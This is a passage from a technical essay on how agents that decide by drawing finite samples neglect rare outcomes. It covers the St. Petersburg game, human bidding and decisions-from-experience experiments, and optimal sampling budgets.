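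With 1,000 samples, the cutoff is 9,966. The truncated game has 13 possible payoffs and so a mean of 13, and the standard deviation of the average is about 4. With a million samples, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is 5.8. Taking a thousand times as many samples reduces the standard deviation only from 31% of the mean to 24%, so the convergence described by the law is very slow.

Drawing more samples tends to raise the estimate. The average is 5 or more in 25% of runs with one sample and in 44% with two. Csörgő and Simons show in *Pooling strategies for St Petersburg gamblers* that the average of two plays is at least as likely as a single play to reach any given level. This couldn't happen if the expected value were finite, because both estimates would then have the same mean. Adding up the differences in probability over all levels gives 2^k samples an advantage of exactly k units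 over one sample, so by this measure each doubling of the budget adds one unit.

### What the discounting rules would pay

An agent using Tail Discounting with t = 2^−m removes a slice of probability 2^−m from each end. Payoffs of 2^(m+1) and above have exactly that total probability, so the upper slice removes all of them and nothing else. The lower slice removes part of the payoff of 2. The remaining payoffs from 2 to 2^m add one unit each, so the game is worth

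(m − 2 × 2^−m) / (1 − 2 × 2^−m)

For small thresholds t, the price is close to m = log₂(1/t). At t = 1/1,024, for example, m is 10 and the price is 10.02. When t is near 1/n, the price is log₂ n to leading order, the same as the planner's typical average.

Naive Discounting gives nearly the same price, 10 / (1 − 2^−10) ≈ 10.01. Stochastic Discounting gives 12. It caps payoffs at 2,048, so it still counts the top 1/1,024 of the probability, which adds 2,048 / 1,024 = 2 units. We need terms beyond the leading order to tell which of these prices is closer to the planner's.

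### The constant and the spread

Suppose the planner draws 1,024 plays. On average, 512 of them pay 2 units, 256 pay 4, and so on up to one that pays 1,024. Each of these ten levels adds about one unit to the average, which accounts for log₂ n = 10. A play that pays 2,048 adds 2 units to the average, and the expected number of such plays is 1/2. A play that pays 4,096 adds 4 units, and the expected number is 1/4. No payoff above 1,024 appears in 37% of runs.

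Anders Martin-Löf turned this picture into a limit theorem in 1985. As Martin-Löf (2001) restates it in *An analysis of two modifications of the Petersburg game*, the average of n = 2^m plays, minus m, converges in distribution to

… + 2^−1 Z₋₁ + Z₀ + 2 Z₁ + 4 Z₂ + …

Here Z_j is the number of plays that pay 2^j × n. These counts are independent Poisson variables with mean 2^−j, and for j ≤ 0 the mean is subtracted from each count.

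*On Steinhaus' resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Csörgő and Simons, 1993) uses the median of the limiting distribution to estimate the median of the average payoff over n plays as log₂ n plus a number between 2.58 and 2.61. About 79% of runs give an average above log₂ n. The approximation is already reasonably accurate for small samples. Exact calculations for 32 plays give an average of at least log₂ 32 = 5 in 82% of runs.

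The table compares the planner's majority price with the two rules at the matching threshold of 0.69/n.

| Samples n | log₂ n | Planner's majority price | Tail Discounting | Stochastic Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 12 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 22.5 | 20.5 | 22 |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 32 |

The planner's price is about two units higher than the Tail Discounting price at every budget. The Stochastic Discounting price is closer to the planner's, but it rises in whole units, so the gap varies between about 0.1 and 1.1. The two-unit difference is the value of the top slice, which Tail Discounting removes and the planner usually keeps at least part of. The four-prizes decision showed the same pattern when the certain payment rose to $3.

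Nicolaus Bernoulli thought 20 coins was too much to pay for the game. That corresponds to 40 units here, because the version he discussed paid half as much. The planner's majority price reaches 40 at about 180 billion samples. At a million samples per second, drawing that many would take about two days.

The spread around the majority price is very lopsided. Berkes, Györfi and Kevei, in *Tail probabilities of St. Petersburg sums, trimmed sums, and their limit*, report that in the limit, the average exceeds log₂ n by more than x with probability between about 1/x and 2/x when x is large. With 1,000 samples, about 1.5% of runs include a payoff of 131,072 or more, which alone raises the average by at least 131. Downward errors are much smaller because the average cannot fall below 2.

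The planner's estimates have an infinite mean at every budget, unlike in the standard example. Pooling 1,000 runs of 1,000 samples each gives a million samples, and their average is typically ten units higher than the average of a single run.

### What never settles

Feller's law describes the planner's average at one large budget. If the planner keeps adding draws, its average need not stay close to log₂ n. Gut explains that, for any number c, the payoff from the nth play exceeds c × n × log₂ n for infinitely many n, because the probabilities of doing so add up to infinity. One such payoff lifts the average above c × log₂ n. The peaks in the ratio of the average to log₂ n therefore have no upper limit, although the ratio keeps returning close to 1. The game obeys a weak law of large numbers but not a strong one.

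These jumps are rare. The chance that a single play lifts the average above ten times log₂ n is about 7% between the thousandth and the millionth draw. The chance is about the same between the millionth and the trillionth, and each time the number of draws is squared again, so a planner that never stops sampling will keep seeing such jumps.

Nearly all of the irregularity comes from the largest payoff. If the planner leaves that payoff out, the remaining total divided by n log₂ n converges to 1 with probability 1, a result cited in *On the rate of convergence of the St. Petersburg game* (Györfi and Kevei, 2010). The same holds if the planner instead caps every payoff at n. The paper also shows that if the cap grows more slowly than n, the total is approximately normal for large n. The irregularity therefore comes from payoffs of about the same size as n, since much smaller payoffs average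 out and much larger ones rarely appear.

This is also why the spread has no single limiting shape. With 1,024 plays, a payoff of 1,024 adds 1 unit to the average and a payoff of 2,048 adds 2. With 1,448 plays, the same payoffs add 0.71 and 1.41. Because the possible jumps differ, so does the distribution of the average, which returns to its earlier form at about 2,048 plays. *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Berkes, 2016) describes this as a circular path through a family of distributions, completed each time the number of plays doubles. The effect on the majority price is tiny, since the constant only moves between 2.58 and 2.61. It is larger for the high averages that occur in a minority of runs.

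### When the stakes grow faster

In the ordinary game, the planner's price responds slowly to computing power, but in Gut's generalised game it can respond faster. The generalised game uses a fair coin and pays 2 × 2^((k−1)/α) units if the first heads comes on toss k, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The chance of winning more than x falls roughly in proportion to x^−α. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary game. At α = 1/2, the payoffs are 2, 8, 32, 128 and so on, and winning 100 times as much is still about a tenth as likely.

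For α below 1, the total of n plays grows like n^(1/α), so the average grows like n^(1/α − 1). At α = 1/2, the typical average is therefore proportional to n. Suppose the planner draws 1,024 plays. The chance that at least one lasts 11 or more tosses is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 63%. Such a play pays at least 2 × 4^10 = 2,097,152 units, which raises the average by at least 2,048. The majority price is therefore more than 2,048 units. By the same calculation, it is more than 2 million units with about a million samples.

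Doubling the number of samples now roughly doubles the price. In the ordinary game the planner needed 180 billion samples to reach a price of 40, whereas here 32 samples give an average of at least 64 in most runs. Tail Discounting behaves similarly. With t = 2^−m, the payoffs it keeps add 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1 units, so the price is close to 1/t. At t = 1/1,024 it is 1,025. The price therefore depends almost entirely on the chosen threshold or, when the planner samples, on how many samples its computer can draw.

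Gut also states that for α below 1, the total divided by n^(1/α) converges to one fixed distribution. According to *Asymptotic behavior of the generalized St. Petersburg sum conditioned on its maximum* (2013), however, no rescaling of the total has a single limit. The later account is correct, because the payoffs still rise in fixed jumps, as they do in the ordinary game. *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited* (2015) therefore gives limits along selected sequences of budgets. Both accounts give the same growth rate.

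### What people bid

The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus suggested in 1949 that most people would pay less than 20 units because they disregard outcomes beyond the twentieth toss, which have a probability below one in a million. Hayden and Platt found in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2009) that people bid far less than that. Their game paid $1, $2, $4 and so on, half the payoffs used above.

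A week before the version with real money, the experimenters gave 20 Duke University students $5 or $10, so that the students would think of the money as their own. Each student then named the most they would pay to play. The experimenters drew a random price, and students who had bid more than that price paid it and played. Another 220 people, most of them recruited online, made hypothetical bids. The median bid was $1.75 with real money and $1.50 without, and the difference was not significant.

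Hayden and Platt then varied the game for the online participants:

- **Truncation.** They stopped the game after 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 flips. The expected value ranged from $2.50 to $8.50, but the median bids stayed at $1.50 or $2.
- **Repetition.** They offered 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 plays as a package. Bids per play rose significantly with the number of plays.
- **Starting payoff.** They changed the smallest prize from $1 to other amounts, and bids changed in proportion.

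If people used Tail Discounting and valued each dollar equally, bids of $1.50 and $1.75 would require thresholds of 1/4 and 1/6. These are much higher than Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1/32, the highest of the historical proposals, so neglect of small probabilities is a poor explanation of these bids. The declining value of extra money is also a poor explanation, because on its own it would lead people to bid less per play for a large package.

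Hayden and Platt infer that people use a median heuristic, pricing the game by its median payoff. Half of all plays pay $1 and the other half pay at least $2, so any amount between $1 and $2 is a median, and the convention is to use the midpoint, $1.50. Truncating the game doesn't change the median, and changing the starting payoff scales it. For packages of plays, Hayden and Platt simulated 10,000 packages of each size and took the median of their average payoffs. This median is the same as the planner's majority price, so it is about $3.00, $4.60 and $6.30 on their scale for 10, 100 and 1,000 plays. Bids followed the curve of these medians but were above it for 100 and 1,000 plays.

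A planner with very few samples would make much the same bids. Its majority price is from $1 to $2 with one sample, and from $1.50 to $2 with two. If it simulates a package of 1,000 plays once, the median of its estimates equals the median that Hayden and Platt calculated. The typical bid therefore can't distinguish a planner that uses a median rule from one that draws a single sample.

The spread of bids is more informative, because a median rule gives everyone the same price or range of prices. A planner that draws one sample and bids that amount would bid $1 in 50% of runs, $2 in 25% and more than $2 in 25%. Among the 220 hypothetical bids, 31% were $1, 20% were $2 and 25% were more than $2. The last two figures fit well, but 18% of people bid less than $1, which such a planner never does. Of 254 comments explaining bids, 13 mentioned simulating the game, in one case by "flipping a coin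 in my pocket a few times", while 105 referred to the chances of particular outcomes.

Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, fit the same data with a model that draws a single sample. Unlike the plain planner, their model is more likely to sample outcomes with extreme utilities, and it values money at less than its face amount. They object that the median heuristic explains little beyond this one game and ignores evidence that people overestimate the probability of extreme events. Their simulations reproduce the effects of truncation and the starting payoff. They also show that bids rise as a package grows from one to ten plays, whereas Hayden and Platt tested packages of up to 1,000.

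Hayden and Platt accept that other models may explain the bids. Their claim that the game's expected value is undefined rather than infinite is less well supported. The expected value is a sum of positive terms, and the sum grows without limit, so it is infinite in the ordinary mathematical sense.

### Median rules and sample averages

*The median-based resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2019) proposes replacing the expected value with the median, and derives how the median payout grows when someone plays the game many times. Because of this growth, it is important to specify which median a rule uses.

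A planner could take the median of its n draws instead of the average. In the St. Petersburg game, this would give a value of 2 to 4 units in nearly every run once n is large, and more computing power would not raise it. In the faster-growing game with α = 1/2, it would give 2 to 8 units, whereas the averaging planner pays thousands. But the planner would ignore any prize with a probability well below one half, as the median maximiser did in the large-prize decision.

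The majority price is the median, across runs, of the planner's average payoff. Within each run, the planner averages all the payoffs it draws, so each one counts in full. An agent that maximises the median total of a package of r plays would pay, per play, the majority price of a planner with n = r samples. However, that agent actually plays all r games, while the planner simulates n games before playing once.

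The forum post *Median utility rather than mean?* defends letting a decision depend on how many similar gambles the agent expects to face. An agent that maximises the median refuses a single Pascal's mugging but accepts if it expects enough independent ones, since some of the promises will then probably come true. The finite-sample planner that judges each offer separately ignores how many offers it expects. It pays more for one play of the St. Petersburg game when a faster computer lets it draw more samples, even if it will never play again.

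## Inferring the rule from observed choices: experiments with people who sample

The typical bid for the St. Petersburg game fits a median rule and a planner with one sample equally well, and Hayden and Platt could see only the bids. An observer often sees only the choices, whether the chooser is a person or a program with hidden code. Psychologists have studied this problem in people who learn about lotteries by drawing from them. The experimenters record every draw, so they can compare each choice with what the person had seen.

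### Learning about lotteries by drawing from them

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students made choices between two options. Half read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons. Each click drew one outcome from that button's option, without cost or gain, and the students could click as often as they liked. When they felt confident enough, they chose the option they wanted to play for real money. Psychologists call choices made this way "decisions from experience" and choices based on stated probabilities "decisions from description".

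A student in the second group resembles a finite-sample planner that sets its own budget. The median budget was 15 draws per decision, or about seven per option. A planner that draws seven samples per option (n = 7) has a threshold of 1 − 2^(−1/7) ≈ 9.4%. It misses a 1 in 10 outcome in 48% of runs and a 1 in 40 outcome in 84%.

The table gives the percentage of students who picked the first option in each pair. The last column is calculated for a planner that draws seven outcomes from each option and breaks ties with a fair coin. In every pair, the first option has a slightly higher expected value.

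| First option or second option | Stated probabilities | Sampling | Planner, n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 chance of 4, or 3 for certain | 36 | 88 | 58 |
| 0.2 chance of 4, or 0.25 chance of 3 | 64 | 44 | 53 |
| Certain loss of 3, or 0.1 chance of losing 32 | 64 | 28 | 52 |
| Certain loss of 3, or 0.8 chance of losing 4 | 28 | 56 | 58 |
| 0.1 chance of 32, or 3 for certain | 48 | 20 | 52 |
| 0.025 chance of 32, or 0.25 chance of 3 | 64 | 12 | 22 |

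The two groups of students differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every pair, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. In five of the six pairs, the planner differs from the other students in the same direction, though usually by less.

The students' draws explain part of the remaining difference. In the fifth pair, 18 of the 25 students never drew the 32, whereas on average 12 of 25 planners with exactly seven draws would miss it. Only one of the 19 students who drew the 32 less often than its probability implied took the lottery, compared with four of the other six.

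### The size of the gap across studies

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, compared 45,239 choices from experience, drawn from 80 data sets, with 31,353 choices from description, and measured the gap between them in two ways. People who had sampled were 9.7 percentage points more likely than people given descriptions to choose as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. Their choices also matched the predictions of prospect theory 13.4 percentage points less often. In prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose when they know the probabilities, people give small probabilities too much weight.

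Both figures are well below the original 36 points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was a certain payment, but on the first measure it was almost zero when both options were risky. Only 28% of the choices in the meta-analysis included a certain payment, compared with four of the original six pairs.

The median number of draws was 20, and in 36% of trials the participant never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Wulff and colleagues also measured how often people chose the option with the higher sample average, as the planner does. The median across data sets was 89% when the sample was missing an outcome and 66% when it included every outcome. When people were told the probabilities, they chose the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time.

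### Never drawn, or drawn and underweighted

Two different rules could produce the gap. People may weight each outcome by its share of their sample, as the planner does, and neglect rare outcomes only when they haven't drawn them. Or they may give a rare outcome less weight than its share even when they have drawn it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe the dispute between these explanations. The researchers who discovered the gap called for a separate theory of decisions from experience, but in 2006 Fox and Hadar attributed the gap to sampling error.

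Enlarging the sample is one way to tell the explanations apart. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, repeated the six choices with three groups. The first sampled freely for low stakes, the second sampled freely for stakes ten times as high, and the third had to make 100 draws per decision.

| | Low stakes | High stakes | 100 required draws |
|---|---|---|---|
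| Median draws, both options together | 11 | 33 | 100 |
| Trials in which the rare outcome never appeared | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Average gap, in percentage points | 27 | 13 | 17 |
| People who chose a 0.1 chance of 32 over a certain 3 | 15% | 36% | 40% |
| Planner with 5, 16 and 50 draws per option | 41% | 49% | 57% |

Tripling the sample halved the gap, but tripling it again did not reduce it further. The rise from 13 to 17 points may be chance, since the last two groups had about 40 people each. In the choice between the lottery and the certain 3, people's choices shifted in the same direction as the planner's as their samples grew. At each budget, they still took the lottery less often than the planner did, and less often than people who knew the probabilities, 63% of whom took it.

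Misjudging how often the rare outcome had appeared can't explain the remaining effect. When Hau and colleagues asked the second and third groups to estimate the frequencies they had seen, people slightly overestimated the frequencies of rare outcomes.

In 2009, Ungemach, Chater and Stewart eliminated sampling error by having participants draw without replacement from a fixed set of outcomes, so that the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities. According to Wulff and colleagues, the gaps in the two experiments were still 18.7 and 22.7 points.

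Researchers can also tell one group the exact frequencies that members of another group drew, as Hertwig and Pleskac (2010) did in *Decisions from experience*. The gap between the choices of samplers and readers was 11 points, compared with 18 when the readers saw the true probabilities. This method can understate the remaining gap. If a sampler never drew the 32, the reader has to choose between a certain 0 and a certain 3, and both the sampler and the reader will almost always choose the 3.

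Across eleven comparisons that reduced or removed sampling error, the remaining gap averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also found a gap in trials where the sampled frequencies happened to be close to the true probabilities. They conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

The remaining gap is a difference between people who read the probabilities and people who sample, so it doesn't prove that samplers underweight what they have seen. If readers treat a stated 10% as 15%, and samplers treat an outcome seen in 10% of their draws as 10%, the two groups will choose differently even though the samplers weight outcomes exactly as the planner does.

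Hau and colleagues found some support for this possibility when they fitted prospect theory to the original choices from experience and obtained weights almost equal to the sampled frequencies. But of the 32 analyses in the meta-analysis, 12 found that samplers underweight rare outcomes and 14 found that they overweight them. The other six were inconclusive or found smaller distortions or none.

People may also give more weight to their latest draws. In the original experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices and the first half 59%. If people ignore their earlier draws, they are effectively using fewer samples than the experiment recorded. But the meta-analysis found this recency effect only when people chose when to stop. Someone who stops after a striking outcome always has that outcome among their latest draws, so the effect may come from the stopping rule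 and not from forgetting.

### Relying on a few remembered outcomes

In some experiments, people make the same choice many times and see the result each time. Even after they have seen rare outcomes many times, they still tend to choose as if these outcomes mattered less than they do. When offered a choice between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, people at first prefer the certain loss, but they switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback.

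The psychologists Ido Erev and Ori Plonsky attribute this to "reliance on small samples". On their account, people choose as if they recalled only a few past outcomes of each option and picked the option with the best average among those. They may have seen the rare outcome many times, but it is usually not among the few they recall. In this account, people act like the finite-sample planner, except that they draw their samples from memory instead of a simulator.

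If the account is right, people's choices should show how many outcomes they recall. Four repeated choices from an experiment by Barron and Erev (2003) allow a rough calculation of that number. The table gives the percentage of choices in favour of the gamble.

| Gamble or certain alternative | People | Planner, n = 4 | Planner, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 chance of 32, or 3 | 28 | 34 | 41 |
| 0.1 chance of losing 32, or a loss of 3 | 60 | 66 | 59 |
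| 0.9 chance of 10, or 9 | 56 | 66 | 59 |
| 0.9 chance of losing 10, or a loss of 9 | 37 | 34 | 41 |

Each of the planner's figures is either 0.9^n or 1 − 0.9^n, because one appearance of the rare outcome decides the choice. With a budget of four or five samples, the planner's more likely choice matches the majority choice in all four cases, including the first two, where most choices go against expected value. The fit is approximate, and the percentages combine choices from many people, who may recall different numbers of outcomes.

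*How Many Mechanisms?* reports a newer and broader test using BEAST, a model by Erev, Plonsky and others that combines an estimate of expected value with small mental samples. For 61.5% of 686 people, who each made at least 400 choices, a few simple rules could account for more choices than they would if prospect theory were correct. With BEAST as the benchmark, the figure fell to 52.9%. BEAST therefore explains some of the pattern that prospect theory misses, but leaves much of it unexplained. The test applies to the whole model, so it can't show whether the sampling part is at fault.

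### Why small samples make choosing easier

Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that people stop sampling early partly because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference between two options, making one look clearly better. They call this the amplification effect.

A lottery with a 0.1 chance of paying 32 has an expected value of 3.2, which is 0.2 more than a certain 3. If seven draws from the lottery all yield 0, the sample averages differ by 3, which is 15 times as much. The choice then looks easy, but the option that looks better has the lower expected value.

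The effect holds on average for any pair of options. Let Y be the sample average of the better option minus that of the worse one. Its expected value is the true difference, but the chooser sees a gap of size |Y|, whichever option is ahead. Turning the negative values of Y into positive ones gives

E|Y| = E(Y) + 2 × P(Y < 0) × (average size of Y when it is negative)

The last term is never negative, so the expected size of the observed difference is at least the true difference. With seven draws in the example, Y is negative only if the 32 never appears. This happens with probability 0.478, and the size of Y is then 3. The expected size of the observed difference is therefore 0.2 + 2 × 0.478 × 3 ≈ 3.07.

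Hertwig and Pleskac calculated how much small samples exaggerate the difference between options, using 1,000 random pairs of lotteries with an average true difference of 15.2. The average observed difference was 23.1 with two draws per option and 17.2 with ten. In their experiment, people who had drawn 12 times or fewer rated their choices as easier than people who had drawn more. People who read descriptions based on the smaller samples also found the choices easier, so the effort of sampling can't be the whole explanation.

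Small samples did fairly well in these 1,000 pairs of lotteries. Choosing the option with the higher sample average was right about 60% of the time with one draw per option, 78% with five and 81% with seven. But the probabilities in these lotteries were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few prizes were very rare. In the standard example, seven draws lead to the better option in only 0.7% of runs.

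### Testing an unknown chooser

The same methods can identify the rule behind a program's choices. Start by repeating one decision many times. If a finite-sample planner takes a lottery whenever its prize appears at least once, it does so in a share s = 1 − (1 − p)^n of runs. The budget is therefore

n = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

If a program takes the lottery in the standard example 95 times out of 1,000, the formula gives n = ln(0.905) / ln(0.999) ≈ 100. Because the count varies by chance, the 95% range for n is roughly 80 to 120.

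An agent with a fixed threshold that makes a random mistake 9.5% of the time would produce the same count. An experimenter can tell the two apart by raising the prize's probability to 1 in 100 and lowering the prize to 1,000, which leaves the expected utility at 10. A planner with 100 samples now takes the lottery in 63% of runs. The error-prone agent takes it 9.5% or 90.5% of the time, depending on whether its threshold is above or below 1 in 100.

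The next test is to change the computing time. In the original standard example, taking ten times as many samples raises the planner's share of lottery choices from 9.5% to 63%, while an explicit threshold would not change. Hau and colleagues ran an equivalent test with people by raising the stakes and then requiring 100 draws.

Splitting an outcome into two less likely ones shows whether the chooser applies a probability threshold to single outcomes. For example, a 0.05 chance of 31 and a 0.05 chance of 33 can replace the 0.1 chance of 32. In 52% of runs, a planner with seven draws prefers the lottery to a guaranteed 3, whether or not the outcome is split. An agent using Naive Discounting with the matching threshold of 9.4% takes the original lottery but refuses the split one, because each 0.05 chance falls below the threshold.

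If the program logs its simulated outcomes, one can also check whether it always picks the option with the higher sample average. Systematic exceptions would suggest that it applies a second rule after sampling.

### When one fitted rule hides a mixture

A rule can predict choices well without being the one people use. Hau and colleagues tested a range of models on 732 choices from experience. Picking the option with the higher sample average predicted 68% of them. Prospect theory, fitted to earlier choices from experience, predicted 69%, and so did a rule that picks the option with the best single outcome seen so far. But these two models made the same prediction in only about 70% of cases. Hau and colleagues suggest that different people may follow different rules.

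Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, treats choices as the result of switching among twelve simple rules. One rule picks the option with the higher worst outcome, another compares the most likely outcomes, one always picks the option on the left, and one always picks the option on the right. The weight on each rule depends on features of the decision, such as the gap between the options' expected values. The model estimates the weights from decisions that have similar features but on which the rules pick different options. If two rules agree in one decision and disagree in another, the change in people's choices helps show how much weight each rule has.

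Seror fitted the model to 9,831 decisions with stated probabilities. Its mean squared error was 0.0117, compared with 0.0222 for a neural-network version of expected utility and 0.0114 for the most accurate benchmark. The always-left and always-right rules received 54% of the weight. This share may reflect inattention, but it may also include errors that the other rules couldn't explain. No other rule received more than 9.4%. On average, 5.8 rules recommended the option that most people chose, and only 0.16% of the decisions singled out one rule. The data combine many people's choices, so they can't show whether each person switches between rules or different people use different ones.

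The same problem arises if every chooser is a finite-sample planner but their sample budgets differ. Suppose half of a group draws five samples per option, the other half draws 50, and everyone takes the lottery if the prize appears at least once in their samples. With a 3% chance of the prize, the two halves take the lottery in 14% and 78% of runs, respectively, or 46% overall. A single planner with 20 samples would take it at almost the same overall rate.

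| Probability of the prize | Mixed group | Single planner, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 10% |
| 3% | 46% | 46% |
| 20% | 84% | 99% |

The mixture becomes clear only in the 20% lottery, where the planners with five samples still miss the prize in a third of runs. An observer who tested only the 3% lottery would infer a budget of 20 samples, which nobody in the group has. Having each member repeat the decision separately would reveal the two budgets.

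## Deciding how many samples to draw

Which rare outcomes a planner neglects depends mainly on how many samples it draws. Drawing more samples improves most choices, but it takes time that the planner could spend on other decisions. In *One and Done*, Vul and colleagues weigh the benefit of more samples against the time they take and conclude that an agent should often draw only one. If that conclusion also holds for rare prizes, a planner that neglects them may be saving effort sensibly.

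### When one sample is enough

Vul and colleagues model an agent that chooses between two actions, exactly one of which is correct. For example, a driver has to take either the bridge or the tunnel and wants the one with less traffic. The agent imagines n states of the world, drawn according to their true probabilities, and takes the action that is correct in most of them. The first action is correct with probability p. The agent doesn't know p, and Vul and colleagues assume that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

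With one sample, the agent takes the first action with probability p and is then correct with probability p. It takes the second with probability 1 − p and is then correct with probability 1 − p. Its chance of being correct is p² + (1 − p)², which averages 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 66.7% over all values of p.

With three samples, the first action wins the majority with probability 3p² − 2p³. The chance that it wins and is also correct is p(3p² − 2p³), which averages 3/4 − 2/5 = 0.35. The second action adds another 0.35, so the agent is correct 70% of the time. With unlimited samples, it always takes the more probable action and is correct 75% of the time. For any odd number of samples, the average is

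3/4 − 1 / (4(n + 2))

The first sample therefore raises the agent's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, and all further samples together add only 8.3. A few samples give a poor estimate of p, but the agent only needs to know whether p is above or below 1/2.

In this model a sample costs nothing but time, and the agent wants to earn as much as possible per unit of time over many decisions. Let R be the number of samples it could draw in the time it takes to act. If a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, three samples are better than one when

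0.7 / (R + 3) > 0.667 / (R + 1)

This is true only if R is greater than 39, meaning that acting takes more than 39 times as long as drawing a sample. The table gives the same calculation for other steps and for a version in which a wrong choice loses 1.

| Increase in samples | Worth it if wrong choices earn 0 | Worth it if wrong choices lose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From none to one | R above 3 | always |
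| From one to three | R above 39 | R above 9 |
| From three to five | R above 95 | R above 25 |

Vul and colleagues put the first of these values at 2 instead of 3. But at R = 2, guessing earns 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 per unit of time, while drawing one sample earns 0.667 / 3 ≈ 0.22. They speculate that an R of about 10 is plausible for psychology experiments, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering one possibility may take a few hundred milliseconds.

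The result does not depend much on how the agent decides when to stop sampling. Agents that keep sampling until one action is far enough ahead draw about as many samples on average as agents with a fixed budget. With up to 32 actions to choose from, the best number of samples rises to as many as 75 when each sample takes very little effort, but one sample is still best over a wide range of effort per sample.

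The assumption about p matters more. Additional samples help more if p is usually near 0.7 than if it is usually near 0.5, where the choice stays close to chance even with more samples, or near 1, where one sample is enough. *A normative inference approach for optimal sample sizes in decisions from experience* (Ostwald, Starke and Hertwig, 2015) stresses that a sample size is optimal only relative to assumptions of this kind. For example, drawing no samples is optimal for a participant who just wants to finish an experiment quickly.

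### Many options or many samples each

A planner with many options also has to decide how to divide its samples among them. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that must allocate a fixed number of samples before seeing any results. Each option has an unknown probability of success, and in the basic model every value of that probability is equally likely. After sampling, the agent picks the option that seems most likely to succeed.

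If the agent samples M options L times each, the option it picks succeeds with an average probability of

1 − [1^M + 2^M + … + (L + 1)^M] / [(L + 1)^M × (L + 2)]

For example, ten samples spread over five options give 1 − (1 + 32 + 243) / (243 × 4) ≈ 0.716. With 100 samples, the possibilities include the following.

| Options sampled | Samples per option | Success rate of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
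| 2 | 50 | 66.3% |
| 5 | 20 | 81.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 86.9% |
| 20 | 5 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 66.7% |

With a total of five samples or fewer, the agent should try as many options as possible once each. With large totals, this does badly because dozens of options succeed in their only trial and the agent can't tell them apart. The best number of options to sample is then close to the square root of the total, and the agent should ignore the rest. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also tested agents that sample in waves and drop the worse options along the way. The square-root rule earned at most 9% less than the best of these agents.

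Extra computing power slowly lowers the threshold of a planner that follows the square-root rule. With 10,000 samples, the planner examines 100 options 100 times each, so its threshold for each option is about 0.69%. Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 0.069%, takes a million samples, a hundred times as many.

The threshold falls even more slowly when good options are scarce. In an environment where the average option succeeds a quarter of the time and very good options are rare, the best number of options to sample grew with the total number of samples to the power 0.64. The number of samples per option therefore grows only with the power 0.36, so a hundred times as many samples lower the threshold by a factor of about five. The rarer good options are, the larger the total number of samples up to which it is best to sample each option only once. Sampling this way works well for finding any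 one of many good options, but a planner that does it will almost certainly miss the prize in any particular long shot.

### Unequal stakes

In both models, every correct choice or success is worth the same amount, but the standard example doesn't have this restriction. A single sample finds the prize in 0.1% of runs, so a planner with n = 1 has an expected utility of 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.009, about a tenth of the 10 units available. In the problem with two actions, a planner with one sample gets 66.7 / 75 ≈ 89% of the best possible result.

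The planner does even worse when it maximises reward per unit of time. At R = 10, it earns 1.009 / 11 ≈ 0.092 per unit of time with one sample and 1 / 10 = 0.1 by taking the certain unit without sampling, so it does best to take the certain unit every time and never sample. Always taking the lottery would earn 10 / 10 = 1.

Vul and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of Russian roulette, where a single sample misses the bullet five times out of six. They suggest simulating high-stakes states more often than they would really occur, which changes the mix of outcomes the planner draws.

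The alternative is to draw more samples when more is at stake. People seem to do this to some extent. Vul and colleagues looked at 25 studies in which participants repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur, and estimated from the choices how many samples people were using. The estimates were higher in studies with higher stakes (correlation 0.61, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.81). This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the samples and the studies differed in other ways. The stakes were also measured in cents, so the correlation is little evidence about rare disasters. Hau and colleagues recorded the draws and also found more sampling at higher stakes.

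Some language models that reason at length before answering do not adjust in this way. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven Qwen and DeepSeek models mathematics exams in which all questions shared one limit on the total length of reasoning. When questions were worth random amounts from 1 to 15 points, the correlation between a question's value and the reasoning spent on it was 0.00 in exams with five questions, 0.04 with ten and 0.11 with twenty. Question order mattered much more, with a correlation of −0.48 between position and reasoning in the twenty-question exams, so later questions got less. When asked to plan, the models spread their reasoning more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions.

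### The best budget for a rare prize

How much more should a planner sample when the stakes are higher? Suppose an option has a chance p of a gain U and is otherwise worth nothing, and the alternative is also worth nothing. If the prize appears in the samples, the planner takes the option. If it doesn't, the planner passes up an expected gain of pU. Each sample costs c units of utility. The planner misses the prize with probability of about e^(−pn), so its expected loss is

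pU × e^(−pn) + cn

The first term falls as n rises, and the second grows. The total is smallest where one more sample saves exactly what it costs:

p²U × e^(−pn) = c

Solving for n gives the best budget:

n = (1/p) × ln(p²U / c)

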